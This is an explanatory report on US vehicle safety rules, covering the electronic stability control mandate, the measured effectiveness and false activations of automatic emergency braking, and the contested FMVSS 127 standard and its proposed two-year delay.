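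The American samples also had weaknesses. The figures for fatal rollovers rest on only 12 crashes of cars with ESC and 9 of SUVs with it. Most of the vehicles with ESC were luxury models, and none were pickups or minivans. But the simulator results, which did not depend on who buys luxury cars, also favored ESC. By 2007 there was little doubt that ESC prevented many crashes, although its exact effect on deaths was uncertain.

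### From rollovers to a requirement

Rollovers killed 10,836 people in light vehicles in 2005, about a third of all occupant deaths. SUVs were especially likely to roll over because of their high center of gravity. The danger had become a public controversy in 2000, when Firestone recalled millions of tires, many of them on Ford Explorers, after tread failures led to fatal rollovers. Congress responded that year with a law that required, among other things, a warning system for low tire pressure.

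NHTSA began publishing rollover ratings in 2001, and manufacturers responded by making many new SUVs wider. That helped, but buyers still wanted high ground clearance. Most rollovers also begin when a car leaves the road and hits something that trips it, such as a curb or soft soil. Keeping the car on the road was therefore more promising than making it harder to tip over.

In 2005 Congress ordered the agency to set performance criteria for reducing rollovers "consistent with stability enhancing technologies," with a final rule due by April 2009. The law did not name ESC, so the agency could choose the technology. It published its rule in April 2007, two years early. Transportation Secretary Mary Peters announced the rule at the New York auto show and compared ESC to seat belts and airbags, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Electronic Stability Control Standard in Passenger Vehicles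 by 2012* (2007).

NHTSA predicted that ESC would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. But manufacturers had already installed it on 29 percent of 2006 models and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011. The agency therefore credited the rule with saving only 1,547 to 2,534 of those lives.

ESC added $111 to the cost of a car that already had antilock brakes and $479 to one without them. Averaged over all new vehicles, including those that would have had ESC anyway, the rule cost $58 per vehicle, or $985 million a year. That came to at most $450,000 for each life saved, with prevented injuries counted as fractions of a life. At the time, the department valued a statistical life at about $3 million, more than six times that amount. By contrast, the FRA soon calculated that PTC cost about $20 for each dollar of safety benefit.

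### Who objected

A few members of the public opposed the rule because of its cost, because the technology was new, or because they feared ESC would take control from drivers in an emergency. One suggested standardizing ESC without requiring it, to allow a trial period. NHTSA replied that millions of cars already had ESC and that it knew of no significant problems with them.

Two parts suppliers, BorgWarner and Delphi, objected to the rule's requirement that the system use the brakes. They wanted a standard based only on performance, which would also allow alternatives such as automatic steering. The agency requires a performance test in which a machine swerves the car at 50 miles per hour. One second after the steering wheel returns to the center, the car's yaw rate must have fallen to 35 percent of its peak or less. The car must also have moved far enough sideways, since a car that barely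 responded to the steering would otherwise pass. But the agency had no workable test for understeer, and it feared that manufacturers could tune a car to pass a narrow test without giving it the full benefits of ESC. It cited manufacturers whose diesel truck engines met the emissions standard in the laboratory but not on the highway. The rule therefore specifies both the equipment and a minimum performance, although this somewhat limits future inventions.

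Safety groups thought the standard was too weak. In *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers*, Claybrook (2007) gave the response of the consumer group Public Citizen, which welcomed the faster timetable but complained that the rule required less advanced systems than manufacturers were already installing. Public Citizen had asked for roll stability control, which acts directly against tipping. NHTSA said it had too little data to show that this saved lives. Its caution was consistent with its reasons for requiring ESC, but meant the rule mainly spread existing technology to more cars.

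The trade association for makers of replacement and custom parts asked for a delay because new wheels or suspensions might interfere with ESC. The agency answered that nobody had shown such a problem, and that each year of delay would lead to at least 1,547 more deaths. Car manufacturers mostly asked for more time to standardize warning lights and controls. The agency gave them that time, but raised the share of vehicles required to have ESC in the first year from the proposed 30 percent to 55 percent.

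### The off switch

The standard allows manufacturers to fit an "ESC Off" control but does not require one. A driver stuck in deep snow may need to spin the wheels to get out. ESC estimates the car's speed from its wheels, so it can register the spinning as fast driving and intervene. Drivers may also want to turn ESC off when using snow chains or driving on a racetrack.

If a driver turns ESC off, it must come back on the next time the car is started, except in certain low-speed off-road modes. Until then, a light on the dashboard has to show that it is off. Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, wanted ESC to turn itself back on at 25 miles per hour, since drivers might forget. NHTSA declined because it worried that people who enjoyed fast driving would then find a way to disable ESC permanently. Manufacturers may still make ESC come back on sooner, and they may block the off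 switch when they think ESC is needed, for example when a tire is low.

A driver can turn off ESC and continue at any legal speed, whereas a train crew that cuts out PTC has to slow down and report it.

### Lives saved, and the prediction

ESC saved an estimated 1,949 lives in 2015 and about 7,000 from 2011 to 2015, according to NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017). The calculation starts from the people who died despite having it. In 2015, 1,411 people died in single-vehicle crashes of cars with ESC as standard equipment. If ESC prevents 37.8 percent of such deaths, those 1,411 are the remaining 62.2 percent:

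1,411 × 0.378 ÷ 0.622 ≈ 857 lives saved

The same method gives 1,091 lives for light trucks and vans, where the estimated effectiveness is 55.9 percent.

The total is far below the predicted 5,300 to 9,600, but the prediction assumed that every vehicle had ESC, and in 2014 fewer than half did. The later count also omits collisions between vehicles, as well as models on which ESC was optional.

The agency's 2015 figures allow a rough but fairer comparison. About 6,170 people died in single-vehicle crashes in models not offered with ESC. At the effectiveness rates above, ESC would have saved 2,330 to 3,450 of them. Models with optional ESC add another 590 to 1,110 lives, some of which ESC had already saved. Adding the 1,949 gives a total of about 4,900 to 6,500 a year, not counting collisions between vehicles. The lower part of the predicted range therefore looks realistic, if ESC works as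 well for the drivers of older cars. The upper end looks optimistic, partly because deaths in single-vehicle crashes had fallen by 2015 for reasons other than ESC.

The effectiveness rates themselves have moved a good deal. These are the agency's successive estimates for fatal single-vehicle crashes:

| Evaluation | Cars | Light trucks and vans |
|---|---|---|
| Draft used for the 2007 rule | 35 percent | 67 percent (SUVs only) |
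| 2011 | 55 percent | 50 percent |
| 2014 | 38 percent | 56 percent |

*Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025) used a broader sample of police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015, most of them not fatal. Webb compared 136 models before and after they gained ESC, choosing models that had not gained other safety features or a new body at the same time. After adjusting for speed and vehicle type, she found that ESC reduced the risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover by 47.7 percent. Both this study and the earlier one found a large benefit, but their methods differ too much for a direct comparison with the earlier figures of 71 and 84 percent.

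### Why it went more smoothly than train control

The ESC rule cost $985 million a year, more than PTC, so low cost is a weaker explanation than it seems. PTC's forecast cost comes to nearly $900 million a year when spread over 20 years at a 3 percent discount rate. But about 17 million buyers a year shared the cost of ESC, and few would notice an average of $58 in the price of a car. A handful of large railroads had to pay most of the cost of PTC, and they doubted that they would recover much of it.

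ESC's measured benefit mattered more. The FRA's consultants had to assume how effective PTC would be, but NHTSA had data from thousands of crashes, so it could respond to a request for delay by estimating how many deaths the delay would cause. ESC also addressed a larger problem. The accidents PTC prevents were already rare, so better measurement would not have been enough to justify it.

Webb writes that drivers are often unaware that ESC has intervened. Announcing an intervention with a sound seemed to do harm in an earlier simulator study, where drivers who heard it left the road about twice as often as those who got a warning light or no signal. Drivers have little reason to resent an intervention they don't notice, and those most likely to notice can use the off switch. But this cannot explain the contrast with PTC, because PTC's main opponents were railroads and officials, not train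 engineers.

Another difference, which may have mattered as much as any of these, is that ESC was a finished product that manufacturers were already adding to their cars. They did so without a formal pledge like the one they later made for automatic emergency braking. All but one of the models that had ESC could already pass the NHTSA test, and the exception needed only a software adjustment. Unlike railroads that shared track, each company could also comply without waiting for its competitors.

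## How automatic emergency braking works and how many crashes it prevents

Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when a crash is imminent, run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it. Pedestrian AEB has a smaller and less certain effect. Both systems sometimes brake when there is no hazard.

Electronic stability control always has the driver's steering as a sign of what the driver wants. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has no such sign, so its computer has to predict a crash from what is in front of the car and brake on the assumption that the driver is not about to avoid it.

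### From sensing to braking

Most systems scan the road with a camera, radar or both. Radar measures the distance and closing speed of objects that reflect its radio waves, and it works as well at night as by day. But it detects shape poorly, so a metal sign above the road can look like a stopped car. A camera is much better at telling a car from a pedestrian or a shadow, but worse at judging distance. Darkness, glare or heavy rain can also blind it.

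Software classifies each object, tracks it and works out whether it is in the car's path. The software then divides the distance to the object by the closing speed to get the time to collision, much as TCAS does for aircraft. If a car is approaching a stationary vehicle 220 feet ahead at 50 miles per hour (73.3 feet per second), the time to collision is three seconds.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the rule that makes AEB compulsory, describes three ways the system can respond as a collision nears. The system first warns the driver with a sound and a light, and in some cars a vibration. If the driver brakes too gently, it adds braking force. If the driver does not respond, it applies the brakes itself. In many cars the driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator.

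### When to brake

Suppose a car traveling at 50 miles per hour approaches a stationary one. On a dry road, good brakes can slow it at about 0.9 g, or 29 feet per second every second. The stopping distance is:

73.3² ÷ (2 × 29) ≈ 93 feet (28 meters)

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers another 110 feet (33.5 meters) before the brakes come on. To be of use to that driver, a warning has to come about 2.8 seconds before the collision. A computer that brakes at once can wait until 1.3 seconds before. After that, the car can only hit more slowly:

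| Full braking begins | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds before the collision | Stops 54 feet short |
| 1.5 seconds before | Stops 17 feet short |
| 1.3 seconds before | Stops 2 feet short |
| 1.0 second before | Hits at 23 mph |
| 0.5 seconds before | Hits at 39 mph |

Braking earlier prevents more crashes, but it also requires the system to act on a less certain prediction. Two seconds before a possible collision, the driver may be about to change lanes, or the car ahead may be about to turn off the road.

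The conflict gets worse with speed. If a driver can avoid the stationary car by moving six feet sideways at half a g, the swerve takes about 0.86 seconds at any speed, while the time needed for braking grows as the car goes faster. Below about 34 miles per hour, the computer can wait until it is too late to swerve and still stop the car in time. At 50 miles per hour, waiting that long results in a crash at 28 miles per hour. To prevent that crash, the computer has to brake earlier, so it will sometimes brake for drivers who were about to swerve.

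Harmless situations also vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If a car made 10,000 harmless fast approaches to other vehicles for every one that would end in a crash, software that misjudged one in 1,000 of the harmless approaches would brake needlessly ten times for each crash it prevented.

### Crash records from 98 million vehicles

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and carmakers pool their data. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the US Department of Transportation pays for the work, and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation analyzes the data. All members, including the companies whose products are being studied, must agree on what to study. PARTS keeps its results anonymous, so they are averages across good and bad systems.

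PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used equipment records from nine carmakers for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these records with police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million vehicles that had been in crashes.

The analysts accounted for differences in how much people drive by using the method NHTSA had applied to stability control. Their control group was crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, since the car's own AEB should not affect those. They also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

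| Crashes | Reduction | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, all | 49.1 percent | 48.5 to 49.7 |
| Rear-end, moderate or worse injury | 55.3 percent | 53.8 to 56.8 |
| Rear-end, fatal or serious injury | 41.8 percent | 36.2 to 46.9 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists, any injury | 8.5 percent | 3.6 to 13.2 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists, moderate or worse injury | 7.9 percent | 2.1 to 13.3 |
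| Pedestrians and cyclists, fatal or serious injury | 10.0 percent | 1.5 to 17.8 |

In nearly 90 percent of the crashes behind the 55 percent figure, the police suspected only minor injuries. The reduction is smaller for fatal and serious crashes, perhaps because more of them involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. The data included too few deaths to estimate an effect on fatal crashes alone.

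AEB has improved, reducing all rear-end crashes by 45.5 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. Few of the newest cars lack AEB, so the analysts had to estimate what would have happened without it by assuming that the trend among older cars continued. AEB was less effective in darkness, in bad weather, on wet roads and on curves.

### What the crash records leave out

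The equipment records show whether a car left the factory with AEB, not whether the system was on when the car crashed. If a tenth of drivers had switched it off, a measured reduction of 49 percent would mean that AEB prevented about 55 percent of rear-end crashes when it was on. The lower figure is more useful for judging a mandate, because a law that requires the equipment doesn't guarantee that drivers will leave it on.

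Every car with AEB in the study also had a collision warning, so some of the benefit must come from drivers who heard the warning and braked in time. PARTS did not separate their share from that of the automatic braking. The 49 percent figure therefore reflects the combined effect of automatic braking and the warning, which leaves the driver in charge.

The choice of control group may also make AEB look more effective than it is. If AEB brakes a car needlessly and the car behind hits it, the crash goes into the control group as one that AEB could not have affected. If needless braking raised the number of control-group crashes by 2 percent, the main result, the reduction in rear-end crashes, would fall only from 49 percent to 48, but the reduction in pedestrian and cyclist crashes would fall from 8.5 percent to 6.7. PARTS defends its choice of control group by citing a separate comparison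 based on the distance each vehicle traveled.

Drivers might also pay less attention if they expect the car to brake for them. PARTS had no data on driving style, so it could not test for this directly. But its count includes any extra rear-end crashes that inattentive drivers caused, and rear-end crashes still fell by half. Inattentive drivers may also run red lights or drift off the road, which a study of rear-end crashes would miss.

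### Pedestrians, darkness and reflective clothing

Automatic emergency braking has so far worked best against rear-end crashes, which kill far fewer people than crashes involving pedestrians. In 2019, according to NHTSA, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people, while 6,272 pedestrians died in crashes of all kinds.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a much larger benefit for pedestrians than PARTS did. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that cars with pedestrian AEB had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 30 percent fewer pedestrian injury crashes than cars without it. The top of PARTS's range for injury crashes is 13 percent, so chance in the PARTS data is unlikely to explain the gap.

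The estimates may differ partly because PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom the systems may detect less well. The choice of cars may also contribute. According to the abstract of *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, the institute studied models on which the system was optional. People who pay extra for a safety feature may be more careful drivers, which would make the system look more effective than it is. Pedestrian AEB probably prevents crashes, but it is still uncertain whether it prevents a tenth of them or a quarter.

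The institute's average also combines very different results for lit and unlit roads. The systems cut pedestrian crashes by 32 to 33 percent in daylight or under streetlights but made no difference on dark roads without streetlights, according to *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), by IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). More than a third of pedestrian deaths happen on such dark roads, so if pedestrian AEB prevented a third of the deaths elsewhere and none there, it would prevent at most 22 percent overall. The two organizations therefore asked NHTSA to require systems that work in all light conditions.

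PARTS did not find that the effect of pedestrian AEB varied with light, but its sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Newer systems seem to work better in the dark. In night-time tests by the motoring organization AAA, cars never avoided the pedestrian in 2019 but did so 60 percent of the time in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

Some pedestrian systems also work poorly at higher speeds, according to IIHS's *Designers must make vehicles safe for everyone, not just drivers and passengers*. This is hard to avoid because a faster car has to start braking earlier. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 1.4 seconds before the car would reach them. At 25 miles per hour, full braking has to begin about 0.6 seconds before impact, which leaves the system 0.8 seconds to recognize a person and predict their path, compared with about 0.1 seconds at 50 miles per hour.

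Reflective clothing helps human drivers see pedestrians but can keep automatic emergency braking systems from detecting them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester and found that reflective strips made some of the systems less effective, Automotive Dive reported. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who called this "untenable" because roadway workers wear such clothing for safety. In AAA's nighttime tests, high-visibility clothing helped some cars avoid the pedestrian but caused others to fail to detect the pedestrian at all.

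### Braking for no reason

A false activation on a busy road can cause a rear-end crash, with the car behind as the one that fails to stop. In September 2019 NHTSA was investigating the Nissan Rogue after more than 840 drivers had complained of it, as Claims Journal (2019) reported. Other cases followed:

| Vehicles | Action | Reports | Crashes alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue | Investigation, September 2019 | More than 840 | 14 |
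| Honda CR-V and Accord | Wider investigation, April 2024 | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA, plus others to Honda | 47 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | Wider investigation, December 2024 | 187 | 1 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Wider investigation, January 2025 | 475 | 3 |
| Freightliner and Western Star heavy trucks | Wider investigation, October 2025 | 347 | 24 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | Recall, May 2026 | 376 | 4 |

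NHTSA also counted 93 reports of injury among the CR-Vs and Accords. These are allegations, and investigators had not established that AEB caused each crash. But many drivers never report unexpected braking. The last four groups of vehicles in the table had between 0.9 and 1.9 reports per 1,000 vehicles.

The five groups of passenger vehicles account for 69 alleged crashes. By comparison, cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 115,223 times in the PARTS data. If AEB prevents 49.1 percent of such crashes, NHTSA's method for counting the lives that stability control saved gives:

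115,223 × 0.491 ÷ 0.509 ≈ 111,000 crashes prevented

The two numbers cover different cars and places, so the comparison is rough. But even if these files include only one in 100 of the crashes caused by false activation, the total would be 6,900, about a sixteenth of the number prevented. For ordinary cars, the benefit far outweighs the known harm, though the people harmed by false activations are not necessarily the ones AEB saves.

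It is hard to determine when inadvertent braking counts as a defect. Volkswagen told NHTSA that some Atlas customers did not fully understand the system's limits, according to the agency's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024). Honda said the same of some Insight and Passport customers, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). Many owners alleged that dealers could not reproduce the problem or told them it was normal.

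Honda has also defended the CR-V and Accord in court. Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord* reports that a jury sided with the company in a class action that began in 2018. According to Carscoops, Honda maintained that the system was imperfect but not defective. Honda still wrote in *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin to dealers dated July 24, that "software programming issues" could cause some of these cars to slow unexpectedly, and offered an update. A week later, it replaced the bulletin with one that presented the update as an improvement to the "driver experience."

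The best-known complaints, about "phantom braking" in Teslas, concern features other than AEB. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, found that the problem arose only when drivers were using cruise control or Tesla's more advanced driving features. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within three seconds, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026 without ruling out a defect. Some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to the company's 2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

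False activations are more worrying in heavy trucks, because a truck that stops suddenly is a dangerous obstacle. One of the 347 reports in NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) involved a death. The manufacturer, Daimler Trucks, said most false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by five miles per hour. NHTSA found that three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system failed at similar rates, while another supplier's system on the same truck models drew far fewer claims. Better design may reduce false activations, but the agency did not report whether the other supplier's system prevented as many crashes.

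According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles because their camera software was "conservatively tuned" and could brake earlier than drivers expected. In all four reported crashes, a vehicle following closely hit the Hyundai from behind, and four people were allegedly injured. Hyundai had proposed a service campaign in March 2026 and decided on a recall after hearing from NHTSA in May. Its new software changes when the brakes come on, and how close the car ahead must be, to match what drivers expect. Hyundai did not estimate how many crashes the earlier braking had prevented.

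## The US automatic emergency braking standard: pledge, law, lawsuit and delay

In 2016 twenty carmakers pledged to put automatic emergency braking (AEB) on nearly all their new US cars and light trucks, and the last of them finished in 2026. A federal standard requiring much better systems is due to take full effect in September 2029, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to September 2031.

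### What the carmakers promised

NHTSA and IIHS negotiated the pledge with 20 manufacturers, which made more than 99 percent of the light vehicles sold in the United States. Each company agreed to equip at least 95 percent of its vehicles with automatic emergency braking. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of up to 8,500 pounds, and 2026 for heavier vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, such as the Ford F-250 pickup and the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500 van.

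The pledge required little of the technology. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it slowed the vehicle by at least 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both. A car could hit the target at 15 miles per hour in the faster test and still qualify. Slowing from 25 to 15 miles per hour removes 64 percent of a car's kinetic energy before impact, but the same 10-mile-per-hour reduction from 60 removes only 31 percent. The pledge also required a timely collision warning for drivers but included no commitment on pedestrians.

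Stellantis was the last to finish, installing AEB on all the vehicles in the heavier group that it built between September 2025 and August 2026. Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had finished earlier, and the other 15 companies make no such vehicles for the US market. The pledge set no separate target for heavy pickups and vans, so a company could have left many of them without AEB and still reached 95 percent overall. Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan nevertheless equipped all of theirs.

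Safety groups still wanted a law. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety is an alliance of consumer, medical, police and insurance organizations. Its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) traces the federal requirement to bills introduced in 2020 and 2021. Even IIHS, which had helped negotiate the pledge, petitioned for a federal rule on pedestrian AEB. The voluntary pledge could not force manufacturers to install pedestrian systems that work in the dark, or to equip the remaining 5 percent of their vehicles.

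### The 2021 law and the 2024 standard

In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards and to require every new passenger vehicle to warn the driver of an imminent collision and brake if the driver does not.

The law left the test speeds and the effective date to the Department of Transportation. NHTSA can therefore move the AEB deadline itself after taking public comments, but it cannot drop the requirement. For positive train control, only Congress could extend the deadline.

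The agency published a proposal in June 2023 and received more than 1,000 comments. It issued the final rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, in May 2024. The proposal would have given most manufacturers four years to comply in full, and the final rule gave them more than five, until September 1, 2029. Small manufacturers and companies that finish or modify vehicles built by others got until September 2030.

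### What the standard requires

The standard covers passenger cars, SUVs, vans, pickups and buses with a maximum loaded weight of 10,000 pounds or less. Like the rule for electronic stability control, it requires both equipment and a measured result. NHTSA (2024) sets out the speeds in its response to petitions against the rule:

| | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| System must warn and brake | Above 6 mph and below 90 mph | Above 6 mph and below 45 mph |
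| Car must avoid contact in track tests | At test speeds of up to 62 mph | By day and in darkness |

At 75 miles per hour, the standard requires a car to brake when a crash with the vehicle ahead is imminent, but not to avoid the crash. With good brakes on a dry road, a car needs about 143 feet to stop from 62 miles per hour and 300 feet from 90, so it would have to brake much earlier to avoid every crash at the higher speed.

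In some tests a robot presses the brake pedal to check that the system adds force when a driver brakes too gently. The 2023 proposal set top test speeds of 62 miles per hour when the robot brakes and 50 miles per hour when it does not.

In one of the hardest tests, two vehicles travel at 50 miles per hour, between 12 and 40 meters apart, and the one in front brakes. At that speed, a car covers 12 meters (39 feet) in about half a second. With a 12-meter gap, if the front vehicle slows at half a g and the car behind can slow at 0.9 g, the car behind has just under 1.5 seconds to begin full braking to avoid a crash, roughly the time an ordinary driver takes to react.

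The pedestrian tests use a mannequin, which crosses the road from behind an obstruction in one scenario. The tests in darkness matter most, because 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, where earlier systems did worst.

Two tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars. It must not brake sharply in either test. Steel plates and parked cars are familiar causes of radar and camera errors, but two track tests cannot cover all the harmless situations a car encounters in traffic.

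The system must also detect its own malfunctions, including when dirt or snow on a sensor reduces performance below the standard, and show the driver a warning light. The driver may then keep driving without the protection.

Manufacturers may not install a control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, although they may install one for stability control. The AEB system may deactivate itself in certain situations, but a driver whose car brakes needlessly cannot simply turn it off, which makes the rate of false activation more important.

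### Why NHTSA went beyond the pledge

By 2022 about 90 percent of new light vehicles had some form of AEB, so a rule that only required the equipment would have changed little. NHTSA argued that the systems had to be better, because the vast majority of deaths, injuries and damage occur in crashes at more than 25 miles per hour, the highest speed in the pledge's tests. The standard's 62-mile-per-hour tests cover the legal speeds on roads with limits of 60 miles per hour or less, where 60 percent of fatal rear-end crashes and 73 percent of rear-end crashes that cause injuries happen.

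The agency also doubted that consumer ratings could replace a standard. Its New Car Assessment Program, which rates vehicles for buyers, had included AEB since model year 2018, and about 65 percent of new vehicles passed its test for avoiding the vehicle ahead. When stability control and rear-view cameras were in the program, only about 70 percent of vehicles had them. These figures are weak evidence that AEB needed a standard to become widespread, because the pledge took it well beyond 70 percent of vehicles, but stronger evidence that a standard was needed to ensure quality, since far more vehicles had AEB than passed the test.

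Pedestrian AEB poses a further problem because the people it protects are not the ones buying the car. Buyers may pay more to protect themselves and their passengers than to protect strangers. NHTSA has since decided to add pedestrian AEB to the ratings, but if its own argument is right, ratings will work less well for this feature than for others.

NHTSA forecast that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles and crashes involving pedestrians killed about 8,070 people in total, so 362 lives would be less than 5 percent of those deaths. NHTSA had expected stability control to save far more, thousands of lives a year.

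The forecast can still support a fairly expensive rule. At the department's current value of $14.2 million for each prevented death, saving 362 lives a year is worth about $5.1 billion, or about $300 for each of 17 million new vehicles. The prevented deaths alone would cover the cost of the standard if compliance added less than that to the cost of an average vehicle. Discounting would lower this limit, and counting prevented injuries would raise it.

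NHTSA thought that manufacturers could comply without expensive new technology, citing a model year 2023 car that could meet the requirements and sold for less than the market average. The manufacturers replied that the agency had not fully considered their costs, but the agency rejected that criticism. The car is good evidence that the sensors need not be expensive, but it does not show how much other companies would have to spend to redesign their systems.

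### The dispute over "no contact"

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main trade association for carmakers, petitioned NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the rule. Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Glickenhaus also filed petitions. The petitioners objected mainly to the requirement that a car never touch the target, which they considered impracticable.

The Alliance had some good evidence. None of the vehicles NHTSA tested in 2020 met all the requirements. In NHTSA's research on 2023 models, only one vehicle could avoid the vehicle ahead in every scenario and at every speed, and it still hit the target in some runs of the hardest test. IIHS had found that three of the six current vehicles it tested avoided a collision in every run, but it had not tested above 43.5 miles per hour.

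NHTSA answered that its legal authority extends to "technology-forcing" standards, which require manufacturers to improve on what they already sell. Such a standard can be practicable even if no current car passes every test. The best 2023 car had come close, even though its maker had designed it before the standard existed. IIHS also reported that when cars approached a stationary vehicle at 43.5 miles per hour in its test, 10 percent of 2023 models avoided it in every run, compared with 56 percent of 2024 models.

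The agency had the stronger legal argument, but the Alliance was right about the engineering: avoiding a collision every time is much harder than avoiding it once. NHTSA's research on three vehicles had found that the moment the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If a car traveling at 25 miles per hour begins full braking 0.15 seconds too late, it hits the target at about 12 miles per hour. From 62 miles per hour, the same delay causes an impact at about 19. A manufacturer therefore has to program the car to brake early enough to avoid a collision even when the brakes come on later than usual.

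The petitioners suggested two ways to relax the test. One was to allow contact at up to 6.2 miles per hour. This would hardly let the computer brake any later, because a car slowing at 0.9 g loses its last 6.2 miles per hour in about a foot and a half, and a car approaching at 62 miles per hour covers that distance in less than two hundredths of a second.

The petitioners' other suggestion, to let a car pass if it avoided contact in, say, five runs out of seven, would have mattered much more. A car with a 95 percent chance of avoiding the target in each run would pass that test 99.6 percent of the time, but it would complete seven runs without contact only about 70 percent of the time. They noted that the federal standard for ordinary brakes allows repeated attempts at some tests. NHTSA rejected the comparison and kept the requirement that every run succeed.

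The manufacturers also asked for lower top speeds, more room between vehicles in the test where both start at 50 miles per hour, and permission to install an off switch. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers," raise prices and do little for safety (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

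The prediction about safety conflicts with the measured effect of AEB, which already prevents about half of rear-end crashes. The concern about unexpected braking is harder to dismiss, because the reassuring figures on false activation come from systems that did not have to meet the new standard. A car that must avoid every collision at 62 miles per hour may have to brake earlier, at the risk of more mistakes. Better sensors and software could offset this, and the standard lets each company choose when its cars brake. But nobody can know how often complying cars will brake needlessly until people have driven them in traffic.

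In November 2024 NHTSA rejected all the main requests. It also refused Glickenhaus's request to exempt cars with manual gearboxes, because such cars were already widely available with AEB. It did clarify the rules for warning sounds and lights, and it corrected an error that had made the test with a partly hidden pedestrian too hard for very narrow cars.

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

On January 17, 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. Its *Petition for Review* (2025) identifies the rule but contains no arguments against it. Those would normally come in later filings.

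The new administration then told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. NHTSA delayed the November 2024 AEB amendments only from January 27 to March 20, 2025, and left the 2029 deadline in place. In February the Department of Transportation asked the court to pause the case while the department reviewed the standard. The Alliance did not object, and the court agreed four days later. The case was still paused in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues, so the judges had not considered whether the no-contact requirement was practicable.

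The department told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing to propose two more years for "challenging aspects of the standard." The proposal came on November 24. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced it, but despite that title the agency has not yet extended anything. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and NHTSA must then issue a final rule before the dates can change:

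| Manufacturers | Current deadline | Proposed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Most manufacturers | September 1, 2029 | September 1, 2031 |
| Small manufacturers, and companies that finish or alter vehicles | September 1, 2030 | September 1, 2032 |

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected" and that more time would make the systems reliable and trusted. The agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also proposed to clarify how far test speeds may vary and to add a procedure for checking malfunction warnings, which manufacturers had requested in 2024.

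The test results may be consistent with the rapid progress that NHTSA had cited two years earlier. That progress was in a test at 43.5 miles per hour, and a car needs about twice as much distance to stop from 62. NHTSA also said in 2024 that current cars did not have to pass, because the standard was meant to force improvement by 2029. The failure of some 2025 models is therefore weak evidence that manufacturers cannot meet the deadline. The rate of improvement from one model year to the next would be more informative, but the announcement does not give it.

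Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. Its president, Cathy Chase, argued that the industry had received more than five years' notice and that 90 percent of new cars had some form of AEB. She found the decision especially hard to understand because the department was speeding up the approval of driverless vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. The National Consumers League (2026) also objected.

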